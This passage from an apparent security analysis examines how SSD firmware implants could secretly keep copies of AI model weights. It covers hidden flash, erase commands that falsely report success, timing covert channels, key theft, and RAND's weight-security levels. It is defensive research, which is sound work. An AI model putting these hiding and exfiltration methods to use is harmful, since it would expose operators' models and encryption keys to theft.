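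The GPU can close this gap by calculating the hash itself after the data arrives. NVIDIA's guide lists a checksum on the GPU as an example of work compatible with the direct path. An ordinary checksum would catch accidental errors, but to detect changes made by an implant, the GPU would have to calculate a cryptographic hash and compare it with a value that did not come from the drive.

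## Whether an implant could keep copies of model weights and get them out

To steal a model, an implant would have to keep a copy of the weights where the owner could not find or delete it, then get that copy to the attacker. Keeping a copy is fairly easy on a modern SSD, because the firmware decides what to erase and the drive has spare flash. Getting it out is much harder, because a drive has no network connection of its own, and sending a large model through the timing signals that researchers have measured on SSDs would take more than a century. An attacker would do better to steal an encryption key, which is small enough to send in about a second, or to wait for someone to carry the drive out of the building.

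### Keeping what the host has deleted

An implant may be able to keep model weights without copying them. When a host overwrites a checkpoint on an SSD, the old version stays in flash until the controller needs the space. When a host deletes a file, it usually sends a TRIM command, which marks the file's blocks as no longer needed, and ordinary firmware erases them later. An implant could instead leave the old data in place and keep a private list of its locations. This would take no extra writing, so the host would be unlikely to notice a delay.

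The implant would also have to stop the drive from reusing that flash. According to Srinivasan, the firmware could either set aside flash that has no block number or falsely mark good blocks as bad, which retires them from normal use. Every SSD has some bad blocks, and the firmware itself reports how many.

Investigators often fail to recover deleted files from an SSD because the controller moves and erases old data unpredictably, even when the host is idle. An implant would not have this problem because it would control the erasing.

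### The 2021 paper on hidden flash

*Forensic Issues and Techniques to Improve Security in SSD with Flex Capacity* (Ahn and Lee, 2021) examines drives whose owners can change the amount of over-provisioning, a feature Micron sells as Flex Capacity. In the paper's example, a 1 TB SSD normally offers the user 960 GB, but an administrator can reduce this to 800 or 480 GB to speed up writes.

The paper describes two attacks. In the first, an attacker who controls the drive's management software waits until the over-provisioned area has filled with old data, then shrinks that area. Some of its flash becomes part of the user's space, where the attacker reads the old data before restoring the original setting.

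The other attack hides data on a pair of SSDs that each keep half their flash hidden from the user. The attacker stores malicious code on one drive and increases its hidden share to 75 percent, so that the hidden area includes the code. The attacker also reduces the other drive's hidden share to 25 percent, which keeps the total capacity the same, so the user notices no change.

Changing the setting would probably not be enough for either attack. Enlarging the user area adds block numbers, but the translation layer does not automatically map them to the old flash pages, so on a drive with normal firmware the new blocks would usually read as empty. Ahn and Lee avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can access the translation layer, which in practice would probably require altered firmware or a flaw in the original firmware.

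The researchers did not build an implant or report any measurements. They proposed a test in which two 960 GB Micron drives, each with a 460 GB hidden area, would store images for a social media service. After a year, they would resize the hidden areas to 760 GB and 160 GB and search the 300 GB that had moved into the second drive's user space. They considered a year of monitoring impractical and suggested loading the contents of a used drive instead. The paper nevertheless says that its analysis "can be considered as sufficiently tested".

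The news site BleepingComputer reported that the research demonstrated malware could hide in this space on Micron SSDs, but that is an overstatement because the paper includes no experiment. The site also considered it unlikely that attackers were using the method at the time.

*Adaptive Privacy-Preserving SSD* (Ahn and Lee, 2025) calls hidden malware "generally unlikely" because an operating system cannot run a program from flash that its file system does not list, unless an attacker has exploited the SSD's firmware. This obstacle would not stop an implant from keeping copies of model weights, because stolen weights do not need to run on the victim's computer.

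The 2021 paper recommends that SSDs monitor the ratio of current to outdated data and warn the host if it changes suddenly. This could expose an administrator who misused the capacity setting, but not an implant, which could falsify the ratio.

### How much a drive could hide

Ahn and Lee put factory over-provisioning at 7 to 25 percent of an SSD. If a data-centre drive sold as 7.68 TB contains 8 TiB of flash, which is about 8.8 TB in the decimal units manufacturers use, then about 1.1 TB of it is over-provisioning.

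An implant could not take all of a drive's spare flash. The drive needs some for its firmware and translation layer, some to replace worn blocks, and some as working space for clearing old data. If the implant took too much, the drive would slow down and wear out sooner. Checkpoints are written in long continuous runs, which need less working space than scattered writes, so an implant could probably take a larger share of the spare flash on a checkpoint drive than on one that held a busy database.

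Empty user space has more room. If the host has filled only half of the 7.68 TB drive, the implant could use much of the other 3.84 TB until the host needs it.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per weight. On one drive, it would fill almost all the spare flash, or about a quarter of the empty space on the half-full drive. If an array spread the model across 24 drives, each would hold about 42 GB, less than 4 percent of its spare flash. Even a full checkpoint with training state, at the roughly 13 bytes per parameter recorded in Lablup's cluster, would take about 540 GB per drive.

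Splitting the model across drives makes it easier to hide but harder to collect, since the attacker would need the pieces from nearly all of them. A server that keeps a whole finished model on one SSD is a better target.

Older hard drives have much less hidden room. The 1 TB drive that Berkman examined had about 400 MB of unused system area, so hiding a 1 TB model this way would take about 2,500 such drives. A conventional hard drive also overwrites old data in place, so it does not automatically keep earlier versions as an SSD does.

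### Drives that leave for repair, resale or disposal

A drive that leaves the building can carry terabytes at once. The implant only has to keep the data until the attacker has the drive, then release it in response to a secret command. The attacker could also remove the flash chips and read them directly, but would need to know how the controller had arranged the data to rebuild it.

An attacker could get the drive by buying it second-hand, bribing someone at a recycling company or working for the firm that repairs it. An implant could also prompt a warranty return by reporting a false fault. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including getting information through a vendor and gaining physical access to devices in other locations.

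An attacker would have difficulty collecting a model from a large array if the drives left one at a time as they failed. The failures would be months apart, and if the model was still in training, the pieces on different drives could come from different checkpoints. The risk is greater when an operator retires a whole array, because every piece of the model may leave in the same shipment.

### Why an erase command is not enough

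Because the drive's firmware carries out any erase command, an implant can report success, return zeros for every block and keep the hidden copy.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides erasure into three levels. "Clear" removes data from the storage that users can normally address. "Purge" is meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory, and "destroy" also makes the device unusable. The 2025 revision leaves most drive-specific details to other standards, such as IEEE 2883.

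On an SSD, clearing and the usual forms of purging, including cryptographic erasure, depend on the firmware. Cryptographic erasure replaces a self-encrypting drive's key, but an implant could save the old key first.

An operator can limit how much a suspect drive hides by filling it with random data and reading everything back. A drive can return 7.68 TB of zeros while storing almost nothing, but it cannot compress random data, so returning all of it correctly requires 7.68 TB of flash. The host must keep secret how it generated the data, or the drive could recreate it on demand. At most, the remaining 1.1 TB of flash could hold something else, but that is enough room for a 42 GB piece of a model, which this method would not remove.

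Physical destruction does not depend on the firmware, but it has to break the flash chips themselves. If the drive's 8.8 TB of flash were in 16 chip packages, each would hold about 550 GB, more than enough for a piece of a striped model. A shredder that left one package intact could leave the whole piece readable. The operator also has to guard the drives until they are shredded, and loses any resale value.

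Host-side encryption protects the data on a drive that leaves by mistake or is too damaged to erase. Once the owner destroys every copy of the key, the hidden data is useless unless the implant obtained the key. The best-known general quantum attack on AES with a 256-bit key would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, so Ahn and Lee's 2025 warning that quantum computers may eventually decrypt leftover data is a weak objection to this encryption. Encrypting the data and also destroying the drive protects the weights if either measure fails.

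### Sending the weights through a compromised host

A drive could also send data out through a host with a network connection. Sending 1 TB would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and just over nine days at 10 megabits per second, though the slower rate might attract less attention on a busy network.

Attackers who already control the host, however, may not need a drive implant, because malware that can read the weights can send them out directly. An implant would help mainly by letting the attackers return after an administrator cleaned the host, or by keeping a copy of a model that the owner had deleted before the attackers gained access.

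An implant could instead get the weights out through legitimate software, but the web-forum method from 2013 would take about five months to extract 1 TB. The method also relies on a website that publishes visitors' comments from the infected drive, and operators have little reason to host one on a drive that stores model weights.

RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The operator can look for unusually large transfers or limit how much data can leave. Monitoring transfers would not detect weights shipped out on a drive.

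### Timing signals on a shared SSD

Two programs that share an SSD can communicate without sending each other any data. When one makes many read requests, the other's requests take longer, and those delays can carry a message. *Secret Spilling Drive*, a 2025 security conference paper by Juffinger, Rauscher and colleagues, was the first study of this on ordinary SSDs.

In their tests, the sending program had a secret but no network access, while the receiving program had network access but not the secret. Each could read its own file on the same SSD. The programs used a shared clock to divide time into equal slots. To send a 1, the sender made a burst of reads during part of the slot. To send a 0, it did nothing. The receiver timed its own reads and treated slow ones as a 1. Because SSDs behave differently, the sender started with two known bytes so the receiver could work out how long a delay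 had to be to count as a 1.

The researchers tested 12 SSDs. The fastest carried 1,784 bits per second between two ordinary programs, and the average was about 965. Between virtual machines, which are supposed to be isolated from each other, the best rate was 1,503 bits per second and the average was 524. At the fastest settings, almost one in five bits sent between virtual machines arrived wrong, but the rates above already account for error correction.

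The tests used mostly PC drives and no storage arrays. The channel still worked while other programs made moderate use of the SSD, but the results do not show how fast it would be on a busy AI server.

In their conference slides, Juffinger and colleagues also list older methods for hard drives. One used the movement of the drive's arm, another used delays from competing requests, and a third used the noise of the drive. The table shows how long each channel would take to send 1 TB of weights or a 64-byte encryption key:

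| Channel | Rate | 1 TB of weights | 64-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing requests on a hard drive | 0.1 bit/s | 2.5 million years | 85 minutes |
| Noise from a hard drive | 2 bit/s | 127,000 years | 4 minutes |
| Hard-drive arm movement | 56 bit/s | 4,500 years | 9 seconds |
| SSD delays between virtual machines, average | 524 bit/s | 484 years | 1 second |
| SSD delays between virtual machines, best | 1,503 bit/s | 169 years | 0.3 seconds |
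| SSD delays between ordinary programs, best | 1,784 bit/s | 142 years | 0.3 seconds |

Using several drives at once would shorten the transfer, but even 100 SSDs sending different parts of the model at the best rate between virtual machines would still need about 20 months. The attacker would also need a receiver for each drive.

Some software channels are faster. Juffinger and colleagues cite one that uses Linux's page cache and reaches 273 KB per second. At that rate, 1 TB would take about 42 days. The sending and receiving programs would both have to run on the host, so an implant could not use this channel alone. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) measured leaks through the page cache between containers and virtual machines and found them clearly detectable on every platform tested. The gVisor sandbox slowed the channel but did not stop it.

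In the SSD tests, the sender was a program on the host. An implant could presumably send a message by delaying the drive's replies, although the researchers did not test this. If the receiver can read a file from the drive, the implant could send stolen data far faster by putting it in that file. Delaying replies would be more useful when the host checks files for changes, because a late reply can still contain the correct data.

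A receiver may need very little access. Help Net Security's *Websites can spy on user activity by analyzing SSD behavior* describes FROST, an attack in which a web page measures SSD delays through the browser's file storage to infer which websites and applications a visitor is using. This is much less information than the contents of a file.

An implant that sent weights out through radio signals or other emissions would need a receiver nearby. RAND lists such emissions among the ways to steal weights, but its experts disagreed widely about how feasible these attacks are. SSDs have no moving parts, so they do not make the mechanical noise used in the hard-drive attack.

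### Stealing the key instead

AES-XTS uses two keys, which total 64 bytes if each is 256 bits. That is about one sixteen-billionth of the size of a 1 TB model, so a channel far too slow for the weights can still send the keys. If each of the array's 24 drives had its own pair, sending all of them at the average rate between virtual machines would take about 23 seconds.

The keys are useless without the encrypted weights, which may be easier to get. An owner who trusts the encryption may return failed drives without destroying them or keep backups with an outside company. Someone who has already collected such copies would need only the keys to read them.

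An implant might not have to send the keys. If it could read them from the host's memory by DMA, it could save them in its own hidden space beside the encrypted weights. Whoever later received the drive would be able to decrypt its contents. Raiu suggested that the Equation Group could have done something similar with disk-encryption passwords.

An active IOMMU would block this, as long as the drive's own files hold no unprotected copy of the keys. If the keys leak anyway, re-encrypting the data with new keys will not protect old copies outside the operator's control.

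### What an air gap closes

An air-gapped cluster has no connection to outside networks. This removes the fastest remote route for getting stolen weights out and prevents the attacker from sending an implant new instructions over the internet. The implant would have to arrive with its instructions or receive them through an insider or an infected device.

Drives can still leave an air-gapped facility. An implant could wait for years, save the weights and perhaps the keys, and release them after the operator disposed of the drive. The operator therefore has to control what leaves the facility as strictly as what enters it, and destroy drives on site instead of sending them for repair.

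Isolation is also hard to maintain for a model in public use. At the highest of its five security levels, RAND recommends keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except in production, where the model has to answer requests from outside. Drives in production servers may hold the same finished model, so isolating the training cluster does not protect every copy.

### What RAND recommends

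RAND matches each level to a more capable type of attacker, and each level includes the measures from those below it. Several affect drives directly or could apply to them:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures relevant to drives |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Disk encryption, managed keys, weights stored only on servers |
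| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Centralised storage on dedicated devices, careful hardware purchasing |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving, audits of hardware source code |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, device inspections, strict limits on hardware suppliers |

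These overview tables don't list drive firmware separately, but the source-code audits at SL4 could cover it and might find an implant in a manufacturer's official release.

Such audits may be needed before SL4. In 2013, Zaddach and colleagues estimated that criminals with moderate funding could build a hard-drive backdoor, and RAND places cybercrime groups at SL3. Signed firmware has since made the attack harder on many drives, so that estimate may no longer hold. An operator aiming for SL3 could at least buy drives with secure boot and attestation.

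RAND also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. It lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a company's main defences. A copy hidden by an implant would be especially hard to control because the company would not know it existed.

The experts disagreed strongly about limits on how fast data can leave. Some considered them very useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, stealing 1 TB would take about three months, but stealing a 64-byte key would take less than a thousandth of a second. Such limits can therefore protect the weights only if the operator also protects the keys.

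RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In *Security*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said AI companies were still not on track to have the option of deploying it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods that developers use to build and improve models. These methods are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and they are also much smaller. Sending 10 MB of training code through SSD delays would take less than two days at the average rate between virtual machines, compared with 484 years for 1 TB of weights. An implant that could read unencrypted files might therefore do more damage by searching for code and documents than by trying to send the weights.

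### No known implant in an AI cluster

No known drive implant was in an AI cluster, and the public accounts of attacks on storage arrays do not mention stolen model weights.

This is only weak evidence that AI clusters are free of implants, since few operators can inspect drive firmware independently. Theft through discarded drives would be especially hard to discover because it need not produce unusual network traffic and the evidence would leave with the drives.
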